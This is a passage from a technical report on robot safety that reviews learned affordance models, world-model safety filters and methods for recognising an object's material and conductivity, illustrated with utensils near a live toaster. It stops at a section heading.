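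Tang and colleagues compared the model's maps with regions people had drawn by hand. They used AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen correct pixel above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. On rendered images, the model scored at least 0.92 in each of four tests, which covered training objects, new items, new categories and new instructions. On photographs of real robot scenes, it scored 0.840, about the same as the 0.836 scored by OpenSeeD, a model that outlines whatever a text describes. After ten human demonstrations per task, a real robot arm using the maps succeeded in 73% of its attempts to water a plant, open a drawer and put a pen in a holder.

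The model learned only what the labelling instructions covered. Those instructions told GPT-4o to avoid "trivial regions", such as power cords and power plugs. This makes sense if the aim is to teach a robot how to use a lamp, but it steered the model away from cords, and a caught cord is what drags the pitcher off the table.

### Predicting the spill before it happens

UAD's maps show where to act, but a safety check requires predicting what will happen next. Nakamura and colleagues' *latent safety filter* uses a learned model to make that prediction.

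Its core is a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z will change after each possible action. The training data include successes, random movements and failures. A second network, ℓ, learns from images labelled safe or unsafe. It outputs a positive number when the scene is safe and a negative one when a failure is visible, such as sweets lying on the table.

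By then it is too late to act, and the robot may have lost its last chance some time earlier. So the filter also computes a value V, which looks ahead. In simplified form:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the state that the world model predicts after action a. V is the worst value of ℓ that the robot will meet from now on if it always chooses the safest action. If V is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

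Take an example with invented numbers. A bag of sweets hangs from the gripper and nothing has spilled, so ℓ is 0.8. Slowing down would lead to a state where V is 0.3, and pulling harder would lead to one where V is −0.4. V is therefore min(0.8, max(0.3, −0.4)) = 0.3, and the robot can still prevent a spill. If it pulls harder, ℓ may still be 0.7 because no sweets have left the bag yet, but V is already negative because even the best next action leads to a state where V is −0.4.

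The filter lets the task software control the robot while V is safely positive. When V approaches zero, the filter takes over and performs the action with the highest V. Brunke and colleagues' filter works similarly once it has a constraint, but a person or language model has to state that constraint in words, whereas here it comes from labelled pictures.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, on a simulated arm that was allowed to push and tilt objects in clutter but not topple them, and on a real Franka arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. They report that the monitor had an F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, of 0.984 out of 1. The filter cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy learned from demonstrations. On the real arm, the filter corrected a human operator's motions when they would have caused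 a spill, and it kept working with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds.

A new colour is a mild kind of unfamiliarity, since a red bag spills the same way as a yellow one. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly trained filter can offer no assurance beyond what its two learned parts, the world model and the failure classifier, saw in training.

### When the model imagines an escape

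Outside those data, the filter can mistake unsafe actions for safe ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that must stay out of two regions. The training data contain no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model simulates a route into that region, it wrongly predicts that the car will jump to a safe spot elsewhere. Because the predicted outcome is safe, the filter allows the route.

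Their remedy is to train several predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree. They should agree about familiar situations and differ about unfamiliar ones, where each is extrapolating in its own way. If u is the amount of disagreement and ε is a threshold, the filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, and the filter treats the unfamiliar situation as if it were a failure. It then plans to stay away from such situations, just as it plans to stay away from spills. Seo and colleagues tested this in simulation and on a Franka arm. One of the tasks was the block-stacking game Jenga, in which most of the ways a tower can fall never appear in the training data. They report that the filter steered the robot away from unseen failures as well as familiar ones.

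The researchers set the threshold ε using recordings held out of training, so that the filter recognises at least a given share of familiar movements as familiar. This limits false alarms, but it can't guarantee that the filter will catch a given share of unfamiliar dangers, because there are no labelled examples of those to calibrate on.

Disagreement among the predictors may not help at all with hidden material properties. A black-coated steel turner looks like the black plastic turners in the training data, so all the predictors would probably treat it as plastic and agree. The method detects scenes and motions that differ from the training data, but the turner differs only in its material, which the camera does not record.

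*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adapts to prediction errors while the robot is running. It compares each predicted state with what the camera then shows, and as the errors grow, it becomes more conservative by allowing for worse outcomes. This should help when a load is more slippery than expected, since the first small slips serve as a warning. A short circuit usually gives no such warning, so the first large prediction error would come only with the accident.

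*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) looks for the cause in the latent state. If the encoder, which compresses the images, gives a safe and an unsafe state the same latent, the filter has to treat them the same way, so it either refuses a harmless action or permits a harmful one. The study compares three designs: a safety classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a world model that also trains on safety labels, and a separate encoder that trains on safety labels alone. The separate encoder confused the fewest states, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

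This is a good argument for training part of a robot's perception specifically for safety, instead of reusing what the task software has learned. But an encoder can't recover information the camera didn't capture. If a steel turner and a plastic one produce the same image, the encoder will give them the same latent.

### New objects, similar jobs

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 give better evidence on how affordances transfer to unfamiliar objects, because their designers tested them repeatedly on real robot arms.

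*RAAP* (Zhuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a memory of recorded interactions. When the robot encounters a cabinet it has never opened, it retrieves related cases, such as someone opening a microwave. It copies the point of contact from the closest match but predicts the direction of movement from three matches together, because a single match often gives the wrong direction. In tests on recorded images, the predicted direction was off by 33 degrees on average, compared with 63 degrees for RAM, an earlier method that relies on one match.

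*O3Afford* (Tian, Kang and Kuo, 2025) presents a model that predicts how two objects, such as a knife and an apple, fit together. The model is trained on one pair of objects for each kind of interaction. For a new pair, it marks the parts that should meet, and GPT-4o then writes a scoring program that the robot uses to choose a position.

In *AffordGen*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) expand ten human demonstrations of a task into 1,000 artificial ones. Their software finds matching points on other 3D models, such as the handles and spouts of a hundred teapots, and adapts the recorded motion to each. They then train a policy on the results.

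| System | What was new in the test | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| RAAP (Zhuang and colleagues) | Other drawers, bowls, bottles and mugs than those in training | 70% to 90%, depending on the task (20 trials each) |
| RAAP | Related categories, such as a cabinet after training on microwaves | 60% to 100% (20 trials each) |
| O3Afford (Tian and colleagues) | New pairs of objects for five trained interactions | 39 of 50 trials |
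| AffordGen (Zhang and colleagues) | Real teapots, mugs, knives and shoes outside the training set | 322 of 492 trials |
| AffordGen | Categories missing from the human demonstrations, such as saws, but present in the artificial ones | 30 of 66 trials |

RAAP averaged 80% success on new items and 81% on new categories, but these averages are hard to compare because the tasks differ. The robot closed the cabinet in all 20 trials, a task that only required pushing the door in roughly the right direction. Without this task, the average for new categories is 75%. The samples are also small. If a robot succeeds in 17 of 20 trials, its long-run success rate could plausibly be anything from about 62% to 97%.

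AffordGen allows a cleaner comparison because Zhang and colleagues also tested each policy on the object from the original demonstrations. Its policies succeeded in an average of 65% of trials, both with that object and with new ones. With DemoGen, an earlier method that varies one object's position but not its shape, success fell from 71% with the original object to 30% with new ones. So the variety of shapes in the training data seems to have made the difference. AffordGen's success rate with new objects still varied by task, from 46% for pouring from teapots to 89% for cutting with knives.

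"Unseen category" means something different in each project. In RAAP, the robot has no examples of the category but has examples of a close relative. In AffordGen, no person demonstrated how to use a saw, but the software generated artificial demonstrations, so saws were not an unseen category under this report's definition. Even with these demonstrations, the real robot succeeded in only 9 of 27 trials. Tian and colleagues illustrate promising predictions for scissors, a coat rack and a spray bottle, but give no success rate for them. For UAD's simulated tests, Tang and colleagues chose new categories with a similar structure, such as a drinks can in place of a beer bottle.

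Learned affordances therefore carry over to unfamiliar objects, often with little loss, as long as the new object works much like a familiar one. None of these projects tested the robot on objects whose appearance is misleading about what they do.

### Success at what?

These experiments measured whether the robot completed a task, so they don't show that a robot which can use unfamiliar objects can also avoid harm with them. AffordGen counts a pour as successful if the policy holds the spout over the cup and tilts the teapot far enough, and a cut as successful if the blade meets the food at a right angle. An attempt can meet these criteria even if hot tea runs over someone's hand or a finger is under the blade. Huang and colleagues' audit showed that a robot can succeed at a task and break a safety rule in the same attempt.

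Most of the failures in these trials were probably also harmless. A gripper that misses a handle lowers the score but injures nobody. A robot could therefore succeed more often without becoming safer, or the reverse.

In 8 of 10 real trials, O3Afford's robot put a slice of toast into a toaster it had not trained on. A steel turner is also thin and flat, so a model that judges insertion mainly by shape would quite possibly mark the same slot for it. That prediction would be correct about fit, even though inserting the turner is unsafe. Nobody has published this test on O3Afford, so this is a guess about its behaviour. But its training does not teach it to treat the two objects differently, and the better it gets at fitting new objects into slots, the more likely it is to insert the turner.

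Shape largely determines whether a robot can grasp, hang or insert something, which is why these skills transfer so well. But shape reveals very little about conductivity, and the ability to ignore appearance, which helps with grasping, may even be a disadvantage when judging it. Colour doesn't affect a grasp, and UAD's policy could handle white markers after practising only with black ones. When the software divides objects into regions, however, it also compresses their features in a way that makes them less sensitive to local texture, which is one of the few visible clues to what an object is made of.

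More data of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose 30% of the black turners that look exactly like this one have a steel core. Even after seeing a million of them, a model working from the image alone can do no better than predict a 30% chance of a short circuit.

Examples of harm are also scarce. A classifier like Nakamura and colleagues' needs images of failures, and spilled Skittles are easy to produce and clean up, unlike electric shocks, fires and poisonings. If, for illustration, one ordinary kitchen action in 10,000 caused harm, a robot would need about a million actions to collect 100 harmful examples, far more than its owner would tolerate.

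Testing has the same problem. If a robot completes 20 trials without causing harm, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Twenty trials are enough to show that a robot can usually open a drawer, but it would take many more to show that it rarely starts a fire.

### Where could the harmful examples come from?

One reply is that robots can have their accidents in simulation. Ye and colleagues' simulated arm could break any number of cups without real damage, and AffordGen's software can produce thousands of trajectories with virtual objects. A designer could build a simulated kitchen with exposed wires, give every object a conductivity, and let the robot cause short circuits repeatedly.

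This would probably help with hazards that someone has thought of simulating. A simulator produces a short circuit only if its programmers included electricity, so they have to anticipate the hazard, much as a rule-writer does. But simulating a hazard is more useful than writing a rule, since a model can learn from the simulated physics which of thousands of arrangements are dangerous. Simulators are also limited by their physical accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues chose a learned world model partly because they consider current simulators inadequate for things like the behaviour of liquids.

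Video of people is another source, and RAAP's memory already includes recordings from HOI4D, a collection of videos of people handling everyday objects. Such footage is plentiful and shows what happens when people handle real materials. But people avoid most accidents, so dangerous actions are largely missing. Nobody in the footage puts a skewer or a violin in a toaster. A model could learn that both are unusual, but it would have trouble learning which of them can electrocute someone. Videos of accidents exist, but they rarely show what the object was made of.

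The most promising reply is that large pretrained models have already been trained on descriptions of the accidents. GPT-4o can connect metal, exposed wires and electric shock without seeing a short circuit. UAD shows that a small model can learn this kind of knowledge without human labels, and Tang and colleagues later extended their method to more than 10,000 pairs of objects and instructions, still without such labels. The same pipeline could be used to mark where each object might hurt someone, and it could include the power cords it now skips.

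A model still has to connect written knowledge to the object in front of the camera. In UAD's labelling step, GPT-4o received each object's category name along with its picture. To label a hazard, it would also need to know the material. Knowing that steel conducts electricity helps only if something has recognised the steel, so the pretrained model has the same grounding problem as the written rule. Pretraining helps with hazards that depend on visible facts, such as a cup near the edge of a table or a cord around a handle. For those hazards, the lack of examples may be solvable.

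### The utensils again

Of the four utensils, the bare steel skewer suits a learned model best. The robot can probably tell from its shape how to hold it, and because it looks like metal, a model with pretrained knowledge has a fair chance of predicting the short circuit. But the robot may misjudge where the tip is, because the skewer is thin and shiny, and Tian and colleagues note that stereo depth cameras can struggle with reflective surfaces.

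The model is likely to misclassify the black-coated turner, the same mistake the written rule leads to, and Seo and colleagues' check for disagreement would probably not catch it. Where the coating has worn through, a strip of bare metal might reveal what the turner is made of, if the camera gets close enough to show it.

The grey plastic spoon looks like metal, and a model that mistakes it for metal will make two errors. It will predict a short circuit that can't occur, which is a minor inconvenience. It will also miss the real danger, that the spoon will melt on the wires, because metal spoons don't melt in toasters. In principle, a model that had seen plastic soften on hot surfaces could predict the melting, which the conductivity rule missed, but it would first have to recognize the spoon as plastic.

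The extra state term in f(state, object, action) is useful for the damp wooden spoon because wetness changes over time. UAD can't make much use of it, since it works from a single still image, and damp wood may look only slightly darker than dry wood. A world model has a better chance because Nakamura and colleagues' encoder combines each new image with a prediction carried over from earlier ones. A robot that watched the spoon come out of the pasta water could in principle still represent it as wet when it reaches the toaster. Whether it does depends on the training, because a world model tends to keep the details that helped it predict what came next. Damp and dry spoons mostly behave alike in recordings of ordinary kitchen work, so a model trained on those recordings may not keep track of wetness.

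## How well can a robot tell what an object is made of?

Written rules and learned models both depend on knowing which objects are conductive, but robots seldom measure conductivity. Most have to recognise the object, guess its material from its name and surface, and infer its conductivity from that material.

### What a camera can record

An ordinary camera measures visible light, which comes from only a very thin outer layer of an opaque object, so the image shows the coating and almost nothing of the core. This is enough for many purposes. Wood grain, woven cloth and rust are easy to recognise, and transparency is visible by definition. People also judge fragility well, even though they can't see it directly, because fragile things tend to look alike.

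Other properties leave little or no trace in a picture. A silicone spatula may have a steel rod inside, and an opaque bottle looks the same whether it holds water or oil. A film of water on dark plastic may not show up. Objects start to glow visibly only at about 500°C, so an iron at 200°C looks like a cold one. The voltage on a wire doesn't show either.

A robot that finds a coating or a steel core can remember it for that object, but it has to check contents, dampness, heat and voltage each time because they change.

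### Learning from people's guesses

*Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhysObjects, a set of labels for photographs of household objects. Crowd-workers supplied 39,600 labels for properties such as material, fragility and contents. The team generated another 417,000 automatically, mostly by giving every object in a category the same label.

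Further training on these labels raised a vision-language model's accuracy at identifying materials from 67.1% to 84.6%, and its accuracy at identifying the contents of containers from 35.1% to 83.3%. The test objects were new to the model, but most came from categories it had trained on.

A language model given only the name of the object's category scored 73.9% on materials, higher than the original VLM, which had the picture. So a good part of recognising a material is knowing what such objects are usually made of. That knowledge works for ordinary mugs but doesn't help with an object made of something unusual.

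The labels used as correct answers in PhysObjects also came from people who looked at the same photographs and did not handle the objects. All three annotators agreed on only 58.1% of the examples. If a steel turner looked like plastic to them, it was labeled plastic, and a model that learned to repeat the mistake would be scored as correct. Gao and colleagues describe the model as capturing human assumptions based on appearance. Their ten properties do not include conductivity or heat resistance.

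*Leveraging VLM-Based Pipelines to Annotate 3D Objects* (Kabra, Matthey and colleagues, 2024) compared how well a VLM called PaLI-X could name an object's material from the type of object and from images. The test covered 860 virtual objects in 58 material classes, ranging from aluminium to seashell and chocolate. The model's first answer was right 33% of the time when it received only the type of object, 56% when it received only images, and 60% with both. The correct material was among its top three answers 86% of the time. Some of the errors were mild, because "metal" and "aluminium" were separate classes and only one counted as correct. The correct labels came from tags added by the objects' creators. Because the objects were computer models with no interior, the test could not include an object made of a different material inside than on its surface.

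A third project went from materials to properties. In NeRF2Physics, the method of Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Property Understanding from Language-Embedded Feature Fields*, software reconstructs an object's shape from photographs and picks points on its surface. One model describes the object in words, and a language model reads the description and lists candidate materials with a value for each, such as a density. At every point, the software then compares the local image with the name of each candidate and takes a weighted average of their values:

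value = Σ wₖyₖ, where wₖ = exp(sₖ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here yₖ is the value for material k, sₖ measures how well the material's name matches the image at that point, and T controls how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose the candidate materials for the coated turner are plastic and steel, with invented match scores of 0.25 and 0.20. For density, Zhai and colleagues set T to 0.1, which gives plastic a weight of 62% and steel 38%. If plastic has a density of 1,100 kilograms per cubic metre and steel 7,850, the estimate is about 3,650, which is wrong for both materials but not absurd for an object that might be either.

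The same average would work badly for conductivity, because steel conducts so much better than plastic. Even a 1% weight on steel would raise the average to at least 10,000 S/m. If the language model listed steel as a candidate for an object, that object would count as conductive, however much it looked like plastic. This would catch the turner, but it would also flag most of the plastic utensils in the drawer.

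Zhai and colleagues tested mass, friction and hardness instead. On 100 objects, the smaller of the true and estimated masses was on average 55% of the larger, compared with 36% for the best of the other methods. Their method often confused stainless steel with aluminium, which wouldn't matter for a conductivity rule. The researchers acknowledge that images can't show for certain what is inside an object, and their software asks the language model to guess how thick the material is.

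### Newer models name the cup but not the plastic

General-purpose models have improved much since then, though more at naming objects than at naming materials. Zhu and Chen (2026), in *VLMaterial*, photographed 41 items, including cups, bottles, kettles, boxes and plates. The materials were metal, frosted glass, mirror glass, ceramic, plastic, wood and paper. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL named the category of every item correctly, but got the material right for 76%, 73% and 68% of the items, respectively.

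Many of the errors involved shiny surfaces, where reflections of the room hid the texture. Metal was mistaken for ceramic or plastic, and plastic for glass. When Zhu and Chen asked a VLM the same question about a clear plastic cup 100 times, it answered "glass" every time. Consistent answers from a model are therefore not enough to show that a material label is right.

Better pictures helped only a little. With a 48-megapixel phone camera, the VLM still mistook a plastic box for glass and a plastic plate for ceramic. Dim light lowered accuracy from 76% to 71%, but it also reduced glare, so the model recognised a few items it had got wrong in bright light. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) studied this kind of instability more systematically in *AppCon-Bench* by changing an object's shape or lighting but not its material. They found that VLMs differ systematically from people, who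 are very good at recognising a material despite such changes.

Specialised training helps much more. In *Hierarchical Material Recognition from Local Appearance*, Beveridge and Nayar (2025) collected about 7,200 close-up samples of 57 materials for the Matador dataset. GPT-4.1, without special training, named 51.4% of the test samples correctly, while Beveridge and Nayar's much smaller, specially trained model named 88.3%. On another dataset, *FMMC* (2026) reports 38% for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and 43% for GPT-4V. These scores are lower than Zhu and Chen's partly because choosing among 57 materials is harder than choosing among seven, so the gap doesn't show that one model is worse than another.

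Beveridge and Nayar arrange the materials in a tree, where steel falls under ferrous metal, ferrous metal falls under metal, and so on up to broader categories. Even if their model mistakes iron for steel, it can still correctly identify the object as metal, which is enough to apply the toaster rule.

But the model scored 94.7% on an easier version of the test, which left out glass, plastics and paint because they have too little texture to identify from a close-up, and merged all the metals into one class. The higher score therefore doesn't cover the surfaces that a robot would need to judge on a coated turner.

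### How new were the test materials?

High scores on "unseen" data can reflect new views of familiar objects rather than new objects. In what Beveridge and Nayar call an out-of-distribution test, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 87.0% on images from a second camera with a different viewpoint. The images showed other patches of the same samples, so the test measured how well the system handled a new view. *GaMi* (2026) describes a system that identifies materials without touching them. It reports 98.6% accuracy on fabrics and tests cups from directions not used in training. The cup test is useful for a robot that may approach a cup from the handle side, but it also covers only new angles.

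A better test for this question leaves a whole material out of training. Beveridge and Nayar trained copies of their model, each with a different material left out, then gave each copy a few labelled samples of the missing material. After 16 samples, the copies recognised the new material about 90% of the time on average. A robot could collect 16 pictures of an unfamiliar material in minutes, but a person would still have to label them. The experiment also used the easier version of the dataset, which excludes plastics and paint.

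Zhu and Chen's VLMs had no special training, so all 41 items were new to them in one sense, but cups and plates are familiar categories. None of these experiments shows how well a model identifies an object's material when both the object and the material are unfamiliar.

### Sensors beyond the camera

Other sensors respond to different physical quantities, so they make different mistakes. The last column shows whether each sensor measures conductivity or the robot would have to infer it from a material label.

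| Sensor | What it measures | Where it fails | Conductivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | How strongly a surface reflects radio waves | Tilted, curved or rough surfaces; very smooth wood or paper can resemble metal | Usually inferred, though metals reflect strongly because they conduct |
| Near-infrared spectroscopy | How much infrared light the surface reflects at many wavelengths | Black pigments that absorb the light; anything under an opaque coating | Inferred |
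| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from the surface | Objects at the temperature of their surroundings; shiny metal; anything behind glass | Not measured |
| Touch pad | How a soft pad deforms against the object | Needs contact; hard materials feel much alike | Inferred |
| Sound | Vibrations from tapping or rubbing | Noise; soft objects; depends on shape, grip and contents | Inferred |
| Capacitive sensor | How the object changes the charge that nearby electrodes hold | Range of about 2 cm; water and metal can both give strong signals | Affects the signal, mixed with other properties |
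| Inductive sensor | Currents that a changing magnetic field causes in the object | Short range; poor conductors barely register | Measured, mixed with shape and magnetism |
| Resistance probes | Current between two contacts on the object | Coatings; poor contact | Measured between the contacts |

Radar has the best evidence for coated metal. Zhu and Chen used a small unit that sends out radio waves 5 millimetres long and measures how much comes back. For waves that hit the surface head-on, they calculate the *dielectric constant* ε, which describes how a material responds to an electric field:

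ε = ((1 + r) / (1 − r))²

where r is the reflected wave's strength as a fraction of the incoming wave's. If r is 0.26, ε is about 2.9, which suggests plastic. If r is 0.5, ε is 9, which suggests glass. A perfect metal reflects everything, so r is 1 and ε is infinite. In practice, Zhu and Chen measured about 28 for metal, presumably because part of the wave scattered away. Without reference readings, their language model took a metal cup with a value of 30.5 for ceramic. They therefore gave it readings from seven flat boards, one for each material.

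Across three rooms, the radar alone identified 42% of the materials, and the camera alone identified 79%. Together they identified 96%, because the radar can distinguish glass and plastic that look alike, and the camera can often distinguish ceramic and glass that reflect radio waves similarly. Every material in the test had a reference board, and the boards were among the 41 items, so the result concerns new objects made of known materials.

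Zhu and Chen then tested four objects whose surfaces look like a different material. One was a panel of aluminium and plastic with a ceramic-like finish, the closest match in these experiments to the black-coated turner. The VLM misidentified all four from pictures. Radar alone identified three correctly, and radar and the VLM together identified all four. A thin coating should not hide steel from radar waves, which are far longer than the coating is thick.

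However, four objects is a very small sample, and Zhu and Chen placed each one about 25 cm from the radar with a fairly smooth side facing it. A narrow, slotted turner at an angle in a crowded drawer would be much harder to identify. The system also made the opposite error, classifying a paper bottle with a very smooth surface as metal or plastic in every room.

Dampness affects the radar too. Wood and paper gave higher readings than tables list for dry materials, and Zhu and Chen attribute this mainly to absorbed water. The water makes the material harder to identify, but a robot that already knew a spoon was wooden could perhaps use the difference to tell whether it was wet, though the experiment didn't test this.

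*Near-infrared spectroscopy* splits reflected light into many narrow bands just beyond the visible range. Chemical bonds absorb particular wavelengths, so two white plastics can have different spectra. Recycling plants use this to sort materials on conveyor belts. *Analyzing mixed construction and demolition waste in material recovery facilities* (2024) lists several systems that sort wood, plastic, brick and rubber using wavelengths of 900 to 1,700 nanometres. *SPECTRA-VLA* (2026) tested wood samples and got 60% accuracy with three bands similar to those of a colour camera, and 85% with the full spectrum. This method is poorly suited to the black turner, because the carbon in many black plastics absorbs near-infrared light, and an opaque coating keeps the light from reaching the steel.

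### Heat, touch, sound and contents

A thermal camera can detect that the iron is hot. *Safe-Night VLA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot with two identical bottles, one holding water at about 60°C and the other at about 20°C, and asked it to pick up the hot one. The bottles look the same in a colour image, but the hot one is bright in a thermal image. The robot also located a warm chicken wing under half a centimetre of cat litter. Yu and colleagues report that the robot did better with thermal images than with colour alone.

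A thermal camera can't detect an object that has reached the temperature of its background. The image also depends on *emissivity*, how readily a surface gives off heat radiation. Polished metal gives off very little and reflects the radiation of its surroundings, so a hot steel pan can look cool.

In *ThermoAct*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2026) used a thermal camera to help a robot pick an overheated battery off a conveyor belt and switch off a hot hair straightener. They report that the straightener skill carried over to straighteners not in the training data. Heat is a good property to transfer, since an object of any shape gives off more radiation when it is hot. But their software converts temperatures from 20°C to 35°C into colours, so a mug of tea and a straightener at 200°C would presumably both get the brightest colour. The colour is enough to avoid burning someone's hand, but not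 to predict whether a plastic spoon will melt.

A sequence of thermal images contains more information than a single one. In a simulation by *TRR* (2026), a model had to locate where something had touched a flat sample of a material that was not in its training data. It was right 99.5% of the time when given four consecutive images and 50% of the time when given only the last one. The model did not have to name the material, so this is evidence about tracking heat across unfamiliar materials, not about recognising them.

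Heat flow could in principle help a robot tell what the turner is made of. Steel feels colder than plastic at the same temperature because it carries heat away from the skin faster, and a thin coating slows this only a little. Son and colleagues mention earlier grippers that classify objects with built-in temperature sensors, which measure how well an object conducts heat. Metals that conduct heat well also conduct electricity well, so such a measurement would be better evidence than colour.

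Touch sensors that measure deformation are less useful for identifying materials. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference*, pressed a soft pad with a camera behind it against 35 household objects. A model then scored each object's hardness, elasticity and roughness from the touch recording and a photograph. They compared the scores with instrument readings using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Adding touch raised the model's correlation from 0.31 to 0.50 for hardness, from 0.45 to 0.53 for elasticity and from 0.41 to 0.64 for roughness.

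So touch adds some information, and the correct answers here were measured, unlike the labels in PhysObjects. But correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are modest, and a soft pad gives way against both steel and hard plastic, so it probably wouldn't distinguish a coated steel turner from a rigid plastic one.

Tapping the turner might reveal what it is made of. Stiffness, density and damping determine how an object vibrates, so a steel blade rings while a plastic one makes a dull click. A gripper holding the turner would muffle that difference, and the robot would have to tap fairly consistently. Rubbing also produces sound. *A Biomimetic Fingerprint for Robotic Tactile Sensing* (2023) describes a robot finger with microphones and a ridged surface. On a wooden stick, the ridges produced vibrations more than 11 times stronger than ordinary robot skin did, but they made little difference on a sponge. The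 signal from rigid objects is therefore strong enough to work with, but this result doesn't measure how often a robot would identify the material correctly.

A robot can shake a container to help identify its contents. Lai, Gao and Lam (2024), in *Vision-Language Model-based Physical Reasoning for Robot Liquid Perception*, recorded the twisting force at a robot's wrist after it shook bottles of ten household liquids, and gave GPT-4V a graph of the readings. Honey settles quickly, while water keeps sloshing. With the labels removed or hidden, accuracy rose from 69% with vision alone to 86% with the graph. The graph shows how thick a liquid is, but salted water sloshes much like plain water even though it conducts electricity far better.

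*RoboCAP* (2024) puts ten copper electrodes in the jaws of a gripper and measures how a container and its contents change the electrodes' capacitance, or ability to hold charge. Water and oil change it by very different amounts, even in an opaque bottle. The electrodes work best within a centimetre, so the robot normally has to grasp the container before it can tell what is inside.

### Measuring conductivity itself

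An inductive sensor works like a metal detector. A coil produces a changing magnetic field, the field creates currents in any good conductor nearby, and those currents change the coil's electrical behaviour. The field passes through plastic and paint. A resistance probe is more direct. It presses two contacts against the object and measures how much current flows between them. Both technologies are old and cheap, but none of the material-recognition systems above uses either.

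They would not give the same answers for the four utensils. The entries for the two electrical sensors are predictions from basic physics, not results from a robot.

| Utensil | Likely guess from a photograph | Inductive sensor | Resistance probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare steel skewer | Metal | Responds at close range | Very low resistance |
| Black-coated steel turner | Plastic | Responds through the coating | No useful current through an intact coating; very low resistance between two bare patches |
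| Grey plastic spoon | Metal | No response | No useful current |
| Damp wooden spoon | Wood | Almost no response | High resistance, lower with salt water on the surface |

The inductive sensor and the probes give different results for the turner because the sensor detects the steel core, while the probes test whether current can get in from outside. An intact coating may protect against a shock, but it can wear through or melt on a hot wire. A robot that relied on probes alone might touch two good patches and miss a scratch between them. The inductive reading is therefore the safer basis for a rule about live appliances.

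A gripper is a convenient place for an inductive sensor, because the toaster rule concerns the object in the robot's hand. The gripper's own metal parts would affect the reading, so an engineer would have to calibrate for them. A robot should also detect foil in a container of leftovers before it closes the microwave door, and a sensor with a range of a few centimetres would have to pass over the food first.

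None of this shows whether the toaster is live. An electrician's non-contact voltage tester can detect the alternating electric field around an exposed wire. It may miss a wire behind an earthed metal case, and a wire that was dead when tested can become live if somebody flips a switch. A thermal camera detects a heating element only once it has warmed up.

### From turner to plastic to insulator

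Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% at naming the materials of Zhu and Chen's objects. Suppose a robot matches that score, names the object correctly 99% of the time, and gets the property of a given material right 98% of the time (the last two figures are invented). If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the result wrong, the robot will get the object's property right about 74% of the time (0.99 × 0.76 × 0.98).

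The robot correctly identifies the coated turner as a turner but wrongly infers that it is plastic. Because plastic doesn't conduct electricity, the robot then wrongly concludes that the turner doesn't either.

Correctly identifying the object as a turner may even contribute to the mistake, because many black turners are plastic, which makes "plastic" a more reasonable guess. In the earlier illustration, 30% of the black turners that look like this one have a steel core. A model that calls all of them plastic is 70% accurate, a respectable score on these benchmarks. But it misclassifies every turner with a steel core, and those are the objects the rule was written for.

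Other errors, such as mistaking steel for aluminium or ceramic for glass, don't change the robot's conclusion about whether the object conducts electricity. A single accuracy figure counts these mistakes the same as mistaking steel for plastic. For safety, a more useful figure would be the share of conductive objects that a system mistakes for insulators. None of the material tests above reports that figure, although some of their detailed results list which materials the models confused.

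The last step can fail even when the material label is correct, as with the damp wooden spoon. Most plastics are insulators, but manufacturers add carbon to some to make them conduct. Many objects are also made of more than one material. Gao and colleagues define an object's material as what it is *primarily* made of, so a screwdriver with a thick plastic handle could correctly be labeled plastic even though the steel shaft pointing at the socket conducts electricity. NeRF2Physics handles such objects better, at least for the parts shown in the photographs, because it estimates materials point by point.

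### More pictures or another sensor?

More training data could probably fix many of the ordinary confusions. Clear plastic and glass differ slightly in their edges, scratches and reflections, and frosted glass has a distinctive texture. The gains in PhysObjects and Matador show how much a model can learn from labelled examples. The new labels would have to come from measurements or manufacturers, because adding more labels that people guessed from photographs would train the model to repeat their mistakes more consistently.

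A robot could even use data to identify some materials it cannot see. If it recognised the exact model of turner, it could look up the manufacturer's description and find "coated steel". This would work for a well-known product with a visible logo, but not for an unmarked utensil from a market stall. Two versions of a product may also look identical but be made of different materials.

Some errors depend on where the camera is. It can miss a strip of bare metal at the edge of the blade, or a drop of water running down a handle, that would be visible from close up or from the other side. A robot can often correct these errors by moving, without a new sensor, as long as something prompts it to look again.

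A robot needs another sensor to correct the remaining errors, because images don't show things like the steel under an intact coating, the temperature of an iron, the liquid in an opaque bottle, or the voltage on a cold wire.

A new touch sensor needs its own training data. Guo and colleagues tried Octopi, a touch model that other researchers had trained on recordings from a different version of the same kind of sensor. On the new sensor, its hardness scores had almost no correlation with the true values (0.02). Differences in resolution, calibration and lighting were enough to make the scores useless. A company that changes the touch sensor in its robot's fingers may therefore have to collect much of its data again, whereas photographs from almost any camera can go into the same training set.

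## How often do current models apply a safety rule correctly to what they see?

A robot could correctly identify the bare skewer as steel and still push it into the toaster. Since 2025, several groups have tested the steps after identifying the material together, by giving a model a rule or a well-known hazard and checking what it decides about the objects in front of it.

### Pointing at what the rule allows

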